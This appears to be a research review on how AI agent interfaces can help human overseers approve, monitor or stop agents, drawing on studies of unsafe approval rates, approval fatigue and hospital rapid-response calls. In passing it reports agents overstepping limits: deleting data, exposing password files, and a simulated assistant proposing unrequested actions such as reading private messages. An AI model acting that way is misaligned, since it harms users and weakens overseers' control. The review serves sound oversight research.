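# Designing AI agent interfaces that help human overseers intervene

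## What does a human overseer do, and what is an appropriate intervention?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by using tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages, editing files or buying things. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent changes things in the world, often through a long series of steps that nobody wrote out in advance, and some of those changes are hard to reverse. An agent's overseer is the person who can approve, refuse, pause, correct or stop its actions. With many agents, the overseer is the user, who has to get a job done while supervising the agent doing it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) put this double role at the centre of the problem in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

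Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging such oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which enforces privacy rules in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person to an automated decision does not in itself produce better outcomes.

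Suppose someone asks an agent to clear an inbox of 4,000 unread messages. The agent archives newsletters, unsubscribes from mailing lists, drafts a few replies, and then proposes to delete everything older than a year. The old messages include a signed lease and last year's tax receipts.

### Approval, monitoring and review

The owner of the inbox can supervise the agent in three ways. With approval, the agent stops before the deletion, shows an approval request (also called a permission prompt), and waits for a yes or no. With monitoring, the agent carries on while the owner watches a running list of its actions and can interrupt. With review, the owner looks at what is left after the job is over.

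Specialists usually call approving an agent's actions "human in the loop" and monitoring them "human on the loop". The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg uses both labels in the seminar report *Challenges of Human Oversight*, edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. Some add a human "over the loop", who, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. This role is further from the agent's work than checking a single task, such as one inbox cleanup.

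The owner of an inbox can prevent a deletion by refusing it beforehand, but an owner who is only watching has to act quickly to stop it. By the time the owner reviews the agent's work, the mail service may have emptied its bin, and the owner may not notice that an email containing a lease is missing because the inbox still looks tidy. Programmers face a similar problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent can delete data or expose a password file without leaving a trace in the program it delivers. Developers who review the code carefully do not seem to bring the same care to the agent's requests. In the paper's survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers.

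Commercial products favour approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found it in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. People's habits are more mixed. Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and 56% inspected the changed lines of code, so many combined these methods. In another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of software practitioners let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% reviewed changes step by step.

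Self-reports of watching agents deserve some caution. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at the interviewers' own company, and found that they rarely monitored an agent in real time. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and the few who did only glanced at it. They talked far more about reviewing finished work. The interviewers suspect that the developers rarely monitored agents because they had split their work into tasks so small that watching hardly seemed worth it. The developers also exercised a good deal of control before the agent started, through lists of forbidden actions and plans they had drafted with it.

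People who use agents for everyday errands seem to have similar preferences. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) reports that users of one such agent, OpenClaw, were content with limits they set before a run and checks they made after it. They resented approval requests that repeated a question they had already answered or were sent where they could not answer them. One user ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, so they kept a browser window open to authorize each step by hand.

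### Four steps, and where reluctance comes in

To intervene under any of these arrangements, the overseer has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether it is serious enough to matter, decide to act, and act in time. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding, and intervening. In the inbox example, the owner notices that the deletion covers every folder, judges that the lease is probably in one of them, decides to refuse, and presses the button before the agent deletes the messages.

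Overseers can actively check an agent's work and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault that raises no alarm. Sometimes they had evidence and misread it, which is a failure of judgement more than of noticing. Their confidence stayed level across tasks although their success at finding defects varied a great deal, so confidence was no guide to whether they had looked in the right place.

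Reluctance is a failure at the decision to act, in which the overseer notices or at least suspects that something is wrong but lets the agent continue. The inbox owner may think of the lease and still approve, because the agent has been right all morning or because refusing means explaining the whole task again. The log records the same approval as it would if the owner had not noticed the problem, but the remedies differ. A clearer request can help an owner who never thought of the lease. It does little for one who thought of it and approved anyway, and who may need an easier way to stop the agent.

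Gaube and colleagues separate the two failures in their list of requirements for oversight. Monitoring depends on detecting and interpreting cues, while intervening depends on willingness, authority and skill, as well as the effort and economic cost involved. They also note that the effort and expense people expect from intervening shape how they interpret cues. An owner who dreads starting over may come to believe that the lease is saved somewhere else. That owner is both reluctant to intervene and sincerely unworried, so researchers who only ask afterwards whether anyone saw a problem will record a failure to notice.

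Whether an overseer can act in time depends on the controls as well as on the person. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had tried to correct an agent mid-task, but it did not get back on track. One had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Two tendencies can undermine more than one of these steps. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without checking other evidence. An owner shows this bias if they approve the deletion because the agent has labelled a folder "expired", without opening any of the messages in it.

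Approval fatigue means that people review approval requests less carefully after answering many of them. Wang and colleagues observe that a single coding task can trigger dozens of requests, one for each file change, command or outside connection.

### Why the number of interventions is a poor measure

An intervention is appropriate if a well-informed overseer would make it after weighing the harm it avoids against the downsides of stepping in. The harm does not have to be severe. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

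Because the definition takes into account the downsides of intervening, neither the number of interventions nor the number of approvals can measure good oversight. An overseer who refuses every action never misses a harm, but the agent never does any work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate could mean that users are careful and most commands are routine, or that users have stopped reading the prompts.

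Signal detection theory offers a way to measure how well overseers tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who check AI outputs, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas. For approval requests, the calculation starts from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the overseer refuses, so 1 − H is the unsafe approval rate. The false refusal rate, F, is the share of harmless requests that the overseer refuses.

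The theory assumes that every request arouses some degree of suspicion. Harmful requests arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the overseer refuses whenever suspicion passes a certain level. Two numbers then describe the overseer. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request on this scale of suspicion. The threshold, c, is the level at which the overseer starts to refuse, measured from the point midway between those two averages:

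d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) = 0, and a tenth lies to the left of a point 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so z(0.1) = −1.28. A d' of zero means that the overseer cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The overseer leans towards approving requests when c is positive and towards refusing them when c is negative.

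A hypothetical overseer answers 100 requests, 10 of them harmful, and refuses 5 of the harmful requests and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. The hit rate H is 0.5 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.1, so d' is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 and c is −(0 − 1.28)/2 = 0.64. The positive d' means the overseer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent, and the positive c means the overseer leans towards approving requests.

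Now suppose that a better display doubles the overseer's sensitivity and leaves the threshold alone. Alternatively, suppose that the display stays as it was, and a stern memo from management makes the same overseer readier to refuse. The formulas give these results, on average, for each 100 requests:

| Overseer | d' | c | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 90) | All refusals |
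|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.28 | 0.64 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Sees better | 2.56 | 0.64 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| More willing to refuse | 1.28 | 0 | 7.4 | 23.5 | 30.9 |
| More willing still | 1.28 | −0.64 | 9 | 45 | 54 |

The display and the milder form of the memo prevent the same number of harms, but the overseer with the better display intervenes less often than before, while the one with the memo intervenes more than twice as often. A manager who counted interventions would conclude that the memo had worked and the display had backfired. Accuracy is also misleading, because the original overseer gets 86 of 100 decisions right, while someone who approves everything gets 90. The memo was a good idea only if preventing two or three harms is worth fourteen or fifteen extra needless stops, which can't be determined from d' and c.

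Remedies for a change in threshold would fail if the real problem were a reduced ability to see faults. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in threshold. Radiologists were once disturbed to find that colleagues read the same X-ray differently, then learned that this was partly because they used different thresholds. They responded by examining every image with a low threshold for suspicion, then re-examining the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

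Tests of automated overseers can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, and varied how elaborately the recommending assistant described its own checking. Across all five models, at least 99% of the errors were caught however long the description was. But as the description grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Scoring the models only on caught errors would have missed this change. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always visible, so the near-perfect catch rate would not carry over to hidden errors.

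Sensitivity is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless requests, and yes-or-no answers alone cannot test that assumption. Calculating d' or c also requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Anthropic reports that 13.6% of paid testers refused a dangerous command planted in their session, but this is only the hit rate. The calculation also requires how often the same testers refused harmless commands.

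A low d' roughly indicates that an overseer doesn't notice harm, and a high c that they are reluctant to refuse, though a high c can also be sensible where harmful requests are rare. This reading fails when an overseer never refuses. Someone who recognises every harm but never dares to refuse has H = 0 and F = 0, and most researchers assign that pattern a d' of zero, the same score as for someone who approves everything unread. To tell these two people apart, an experimenter has to record suspicion separately from the decision, for example by asking overseers to rate how dangerous each request seems before they answer it.

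## How often do overseers fail to intervene, and do they see the problem when they fail?

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how often people refuse a dangerous request from a coding agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, so none of their own projects were at risk. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

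Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, so the unsafe approval rate was 86.4%. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action, on the same commands, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused just six that it had allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. If the same testers had worked alongside the check, their refusals would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

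Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who saw the command late may have been more careless from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the failures, since about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early.

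The company had a stake in the result because good performance by the testers would have weakened the case for making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. It announced that change in the same article that reported the experiment. The article does not include the commands or the testers' instructions.

The setting may also have encouraged approval. Of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester could have read a command to wipe a disk and sensibly approved it, reasoning that the disk belonged to the vendor. Another could have clicked without reading, or been worried by the command but approved it to get on with the job. The results don't distinguish between these cases. Anthropic's article doesn't report how long testers took to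 answer, or whether they could explain afterwards what the command would have done.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. If the testers read as carefully as these practitioners say they do, many testers must have read a dangerous command and approved it anyway. But people may overstate how carefully they read.

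A smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found a lower failure rate. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. The interface described each action to them in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money.

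This group approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions (40.3%) and 94.1% of the required ones (a false refusal rate of 5.9%). For the group as a whole, these figures give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.8 and a threshold (c) of about 0.7, which means participants could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but leaned towards approving.

Not all of their approvals were mistakes. Almost nine in ten let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. About a third let it read private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Only about one in five let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted any action outside the task as overreach, whether or not it would do harm, so the 40.3% is not strictly an unsafe approval rate. The sessions also averaged only about 11 minutes,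 and a plain description of a purchase is easier to judge than a shell command in the middle of a programming job.

### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Data from real use are more realistic than data from staged tests, but they rarely show which requests were harmful. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code and the earlier figure of 93% cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore do not measure how often overseers fail to intervene.

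When harmful requests are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how overseers handle the harmless ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. One overseer refuses all 10 harmful requests and, by mistake, 20 harmless ones. Another refuses 30 requests at random without reading any. Both approve 97% of requests, but the second overseer can expect to approve nine or ten of the harmful ones.

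Dangerous actions are probably rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers built on its models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. An irreversible action may be harmless, and the estimate comes from Anthropic's own model rather than human reviewers. But if requests in Claude Code are similar, even a very attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

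Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many users are therefore willing to say no to the agent, so a general unwillingness to refuse it is a poor explanation for the 97%. Anthropic takes the rejections as a sign that users look harder at plans than at single commands. That may be right, but a user can reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong thing, so the rejections do not show that users would spot a dangerous command inside a plan.

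Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval requests more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more. According to Anthropic, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval requests in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns (stretches of work that end when the agent finishes, the agent asks something, or the user interrupts), and more experienced users in around 9%.

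Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The figures also fit other explanations. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged around five a day. These heavy users may have supervised agents differently from the start. An agent that never stops for approval may also work longer in each turn, giving the user more time to interrupt it.

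Users may interrupt an agent more often without catching more harm. Anthropic used its own model to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had already received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that these employees had stopped paying attention, because they had less to correct.

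### What people see when they check finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* tested whether overseers notice problems, and what they do about them, by planting faults in a coding agent's work. The 36 participants, who all programmed in Python, each completed six short tasks with the agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it had a visible fault, which made the supplied checks fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

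In one task, the agent's code for adding up a club member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example could not expose the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the experimenters had usable results, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average. The experimenters also recorded how far each attempt got:

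| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that was not there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In 39 of the 43 failures, the participant never recognised the defect. Reluctance to intervene could have contributed to at most the other four, and even in those, the participants may have tried to fix the defect and failed.

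The confidence ratings also suggest that participants had not noticed the defects. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Someone who suspected a defect but kept quiet would probably have given a lower rating.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed one. They also spent longer on tasks in which they recognised a defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), although some of that time presumably went on fixing it.

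After seeing the results of their first three tasks, participants resolved more of the silent defects, 51% in the second round compared with 28% in the first. They checked about as often, making at least one additional check in about 91% of attempts in each round, but their checks were more likely to expose the defect and they interpreted the results more accurately. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, averaging 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

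A visible failure may make people more vigilant, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These figures come from only 12 and six people respectively. The difference remained after the experimenters adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it only suggestive. Across the whole experiment, participants were about as likely to catch a silent defect before their first visible failure as after it.

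Programming skill helped more than familiarity with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. An overseer apparently needs to understand the work to know which test might expose a mistake.

### Divided attention and narrow attention

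Research on older kinds of automation suggests another reason people miss problems. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than its chance of failure warrants. They found that complacency arises when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. They also report that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not get rid of it.

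People who use agents often divide their attention in this way, because they hand over tasks to be free to do something else. Before its main experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described giving an agent an instruction, doing something else and coming back only to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Anthropic's testers also had to answer permission prompts in the middle of a coding study.

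Complacency is a weaker explanation for why participants missed the silent defects. They had one task at a time and nothing else to monitor, and most made extra checks. They failed mainly because they chose tests that could not expose the defect. However, participants may have become less vigilant after a single correct task, which would resemble complacency because it would mean that a little reliable work restored their trust in the agent.

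Watching an agent in real time can also make an overseer's attention too narrow. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-ticked boxes, trick questions and forced registration. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on another eight by watching a recording of its work. The experimenters counted letting the video run as approval and skipping ahead as disagreement.

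Supervision seemed to protect people from manipulation. With pre-ticked boxes, for example, 33% of participants avoided the trap when working alone and 80% when supervising the agent. Tang and colleagues write that avoidance improved for 14 of the 16 designs, but their results table shows improvement for only ten. Avoidance was 100% in both conditions for four designs and fell for two. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person could change a rate by about nine percentage points.

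Participants avoided more of the manipulation when supervising the agent than when working alone, but they noticed less of it. They reported no awareness of manipulation in 66% of their answers after supervising the agent, compared with 59% after working alone. Several had looked only at the item the agent selected and missed what the website was doing with the others. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." The display added to the problem by showing the agent's plan and actions in separate panels, and eight participants described having to switch back and forth between them.

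Tang and colleagues attribute the better results to caution. Participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without having noticed the website's manipulative design. Since every website contained such a design, the experiment could not measure how often the same caution would have led participants to stop an agent on an honest website.

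The agent also accounts for some of the avoidance. When tested without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Between 25% and 82% of overseers avoided the manipulation on those five, so people did worst where the agent had left the decision to them. On forced registration, one of the five, overseers avoided the manipulation less often than people working alone.

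A related question is when to intervene with physical robots. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and five experienced operators) to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Everyone saw the same recording of each run and could intervene once, by choosing a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

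Novices stepped in earlier than the other two groups. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to free itself because they knew that it sometimes could. Novices' interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot covered compared with leaving it alone, whereas the other two groups' interventions did help. An overseer who waits is therefore not always failing to act. The novices had little sense that their interventions were less useful. Their average confidence rating was 7.0 out of 10, close to the experienced operators' 6.8, although only 19 of the 27 participants gave a rating.

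In one tunnel system, late in the run, the robot turned into a long passage it had already explored instead of a shorter one it had not. Only a few participants noticed the mistake and corrected it, and on average the robot did better in that system without human help. The robot was still driving smoothly, so participants lacked the obvious cue they had when it stopped against a wall. The programmers similarly missed defects in code that had passed its checks.

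### Knowing the risks without checking the request

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives little support to the idea that knowing what agents can do wrong makes overseers check more closely. Nearly three-quarters of the developers who answered the question knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

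Developers who knew of problems were more likely to say they often approved requests without close review. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents (odds ratio 2.76, 95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). Learning about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless, and developers who follow security news may be more candid about their own habits, which a survey cannot correct for. The respondents were volunteers rather than a representative sample, and nobody observed what they approved.

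The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. People who worried more about agents were somewhat more likely to take privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their instructions, but no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access.

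Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to let through four types of sensitive action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check. It is also possible that careful developers are more likely both to inspect changes and to stop sensitive actions.

These developers knew about the risks in general, which is different from noticing that a particular request is dangerous. Someone who approves a command without reading it has not noticed the danger, even if they know what such commands can do. They may have decided that reading it was not worth the effort. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said "I know it is not good" about not checking an agent's work, and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. A participant in the main experiment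 said they had put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Both held back from checking, whereas a reluctant overseer already suspects that something is wrong.

### How much of the failure is reluctance?

Some overseers never get a chance to notice the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with users' files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and the user can't tell from the request whether that code is harmful.

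People refuse unsafe actions more often when the request reveals the danger. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55.0% of unsafe actions with a conventional request and 24.2% with the most informative design. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information, so many who approved the conventional requests must have lacked facts that would have led them to refuse. Participants who approved unsafe actions under the most informative design had the relevant facts on the screen, but they may have overlooked them, misjudged them, or understood them and approved anyway.

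Only *Looks Fine to Me* tracked individual failures closely enough to measure how many came from not noticing the problem. The share was 39 out of 43, or about 91%, but this was for hidden defects in finished code, and there is no good reason to expect the same share for approval requests. Anthropic's testers saw a clearly dangerous command, and most would probably have recognised the danger if they had read it. The likely explanations for their approvals are that they didn't read the command, trusted the test environment or were reluctant to intervene. The experiment does not show how many of the 910 approvals each explanation accounts for.

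People may keep using agents despite having doubts about them. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 62.6% of 115 practitioners expressed doubt about whether agents were doing what they claimed. But the survey did not connect those doubts to particular approvals, so we cannot use it to determine how often people suspected a problem and approved anyway.

None of the experiments on agents described here measured how suspicious people were of an action just before they decided whether to stop it. The experiments also gave people few reasons not to intervene. Anthropic's testers had no project of their own to delay, Tang's participants could skip part of a recording, and the programmers could correct the agent's code themselves. An overseer at work may be more reluctant to stop an agent that is almost finished when a deadline is an hour away.

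## What does it cost an overseer to stop an agent?

Suppose an office worker has asked an agent to tidy a company's customer database. After two hours, the agent is about to merge thousands of records that look like duplicates, but the worker suspects that some belong to different people with the same name. Stopping the agent would leave the database half changed, so the worker would have to restore the old copy, find out what went wrong, write better instructions and run the job again. A sales report due that afternoon would be late. If the records turned out to be duplicates, the worker would have delayed the sales team unnecessarily. A manager might also ask why they overruled a system that the company bought because it makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

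### When is stopping worth the cost?

Call the cost of stopping C, the loss that stopping would prevent L, and the probability of that loss p. Stopping costs C whether or not the suspicion is right. Letting the agent continue usually costs nothing but occasionally costs L, which comes to pL on average. Stopping is the better choice when pL is larger than C, or in other words when

p > C / L

Suppose that the company would need 100 hours to repair wrongly merged records, that it would lose two hours by stopping the agent, and that the worker puts the chance of harm at 5%. The company would lose five hours on average by letting the agent run, so it would want the worker to stop it. The same is true whenever the chance of harm is above 2/100, or 2%.

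The worker, however, would not do most of the repairs. If an overseer pays the whole cost of stopping but bears only a share s of the loss, the overseer's own threshold is

p > C / (sL)

With s = 0.2, the worker's threshold is 2/20, or 10%. A worker who counts only their own hours will let the agent run, even after noticing the danger and estimating it correctly, because stopping takes two hours of their time and saves them one on average. If the company saved the agent's progress so that stopping took only half an hour, the threshold would fall to 0.5/20, or 2.5%, and the worker would stop the agent.

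Embarrassment complicates the sum because it arises only when the alarm was false. If a false alarm is as unpleasant to the overseer as losing E hours, it adds (1 − p)E to the average cost of stopping, and the threshold becomes (C + E)/(sL + E). An embarrassment worth one hour is enough to undo the benefit of saving the agent's progress:

| Who decides | Cost of stopping | Threshold | Decision at p = 5% |
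|---|---|---|---|
| Company, bearing the whole loss | 2 hours | 2% | Stop |
| Worker, bearing a fifth of the loss | 2 hours | 10% | Continue |
| Same worker, with progress saved | 0.5 hours | 2.5% | Stop |
| Same worker, also fearing embarrassment | 0.5 hours, plus 1 hour if the alarm is false | 7.1% | Continue |

An overseer should also expect false alarms. When the chance of harm is 5%, 19 out of 20 stops prevent nothing, even though each was the right decision. Someone who applied the company's threshold perfectly would seem to their colleagues to worry too much.

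The rule holds only if stopping prevents the whole loss. If the agent has already merged half of the records, stopping may save only half of the 100 hours, which would double the threshold. The rule also describes what a calculating person would do, and real overseers may not decide this way. To find out, researchers need cases in which people saw the warning signs and did not intervene.

### Hospital staff who see the signs and do not call

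Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a small group of intensive care staff who come to an ordinary ward when a patient's condition worsens. Ward staff are supposed to call the team when a patient meets written criteria, such as taking more than 30 breaths a minute. A nurse's concern can also be enough. If a patient meets the criteria and nobody calls before a serious event such as a cardiac arrest, researchers call this "afferent limb failure". The afferent limb is the part of the system that detects trouble and raises the alarm.

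Hospital staff often call rapid response teams late or not at all. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies. In the nine that reported late or missing calls, staff made these errors for between 21% and 57% of patients who met the calling criteria. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) found afferent limb failure in 22% of 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital.

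Some of these failures happen because nobody notices the problem. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* describes a hospital where staff followed the whole procedure in only 12 of 144 serious events and took the patient's measurements late in 81% of the cases. The failure rate alone therefore doesn't measure how often staff were reluctant to call.

*What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?*, by Shearer, Marshall and colleagues, examined why staff don't call the rapid response team when a patient meets the criteria for calling it. On one day in 2009, the researchers checked the charts of 570 patients in four Melbourne hospitals and found 23 who had met the criteria in the previous 24 hours. Staff had not called the team for 10 of them. Over the following weeks, the researchers identified another 31 missed calls, all for patients who went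 on to have a cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care or another serious event. They interviewed 91 of the doctors and nurses involved.

Of these 91 people, 63 (69%) had recognised that the patient met the criteria, and 69 (76%) had been quite or very concerned. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, most programmers who let a defect through had never recognised it. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because several of the hospital staff may have looked after the same patient. Staff also knew by the time of the interview that the patient had come to harm, which may have affected how worried they remembered being.

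Of the 83 people who answered these questions, 54% said that the situation had seemed under control on the ward, a more common reason than fear of colleagues. Another 30% said that the intensive care team was already involved but had no free bed, and 17% thought that the doctors present had enough experience with that kind of patient. About 40% felt that ward staff should be able to manage by themselves. Some expected a negative or hostile response to a call, 13% from nurses and 27% from doctors, but 48% expected nurses to support whatever they did.

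Staff who say that a patient was under control are saying that p was low, and on their wards it usually was. Only one of the 23 patients in the one-day survey had a serious adverse event. Ward staff had not called for that patient, who then needed several operations and a long stay in intensive care. The calls that staff did make may have protected some of the others, but most calls must have seemed unnecessary to them. Shearer and colleagues suggest that this is why staff take years to accept such a system. By the rule above, though, a risk of 1 in 23 easily justifies a call if the patient might die and the call only requires a visit from a team that exists for the purpose.

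The sense that things are under control may itself depend on the drawbacks of calling the rapid response team. Nurses have described these drawbacks in interviews, although interviews cannot measure how often they decide whether a nurse calls. *Hospital system barriers to rapid response team activation* (2015), based on interviews with 12 nurses, identified the need to justify the call as the most powerful constraint, especially when the patient's decline was subtle or gradual. The six Canadian nurses interviewed for *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025) worried about embarrassing themselves with an inappropriate call and about taking the team away from somebody sicker. Some also found it intimidating that a call could go out over a loudspeaker to the entire hospital. Three of the six knew that Fitzgerald worked in the hospital's rapid response team, so they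 may have toned down any criticism of it.

Surveys suggest that fear of criticism affects a minority. In a Canadian survey that Difonzo cites, 15% of nurses feared criticism for calling, while 76% would first alert the doctor responsible for the patient, a habit that has more to do with rank than with fear.

Closer monitoring did not remove the problem. In one study in Difonzo's review, staff failed to call for 81% of patients on wards with automated monitoring, compared with 53% on wards without it. The difference could arise because automated equipment records more abnormal readings, which gives researchers more missed calls to count. Even so, in most of these cases the equipment had supplied the warning signs and staff still did not call.

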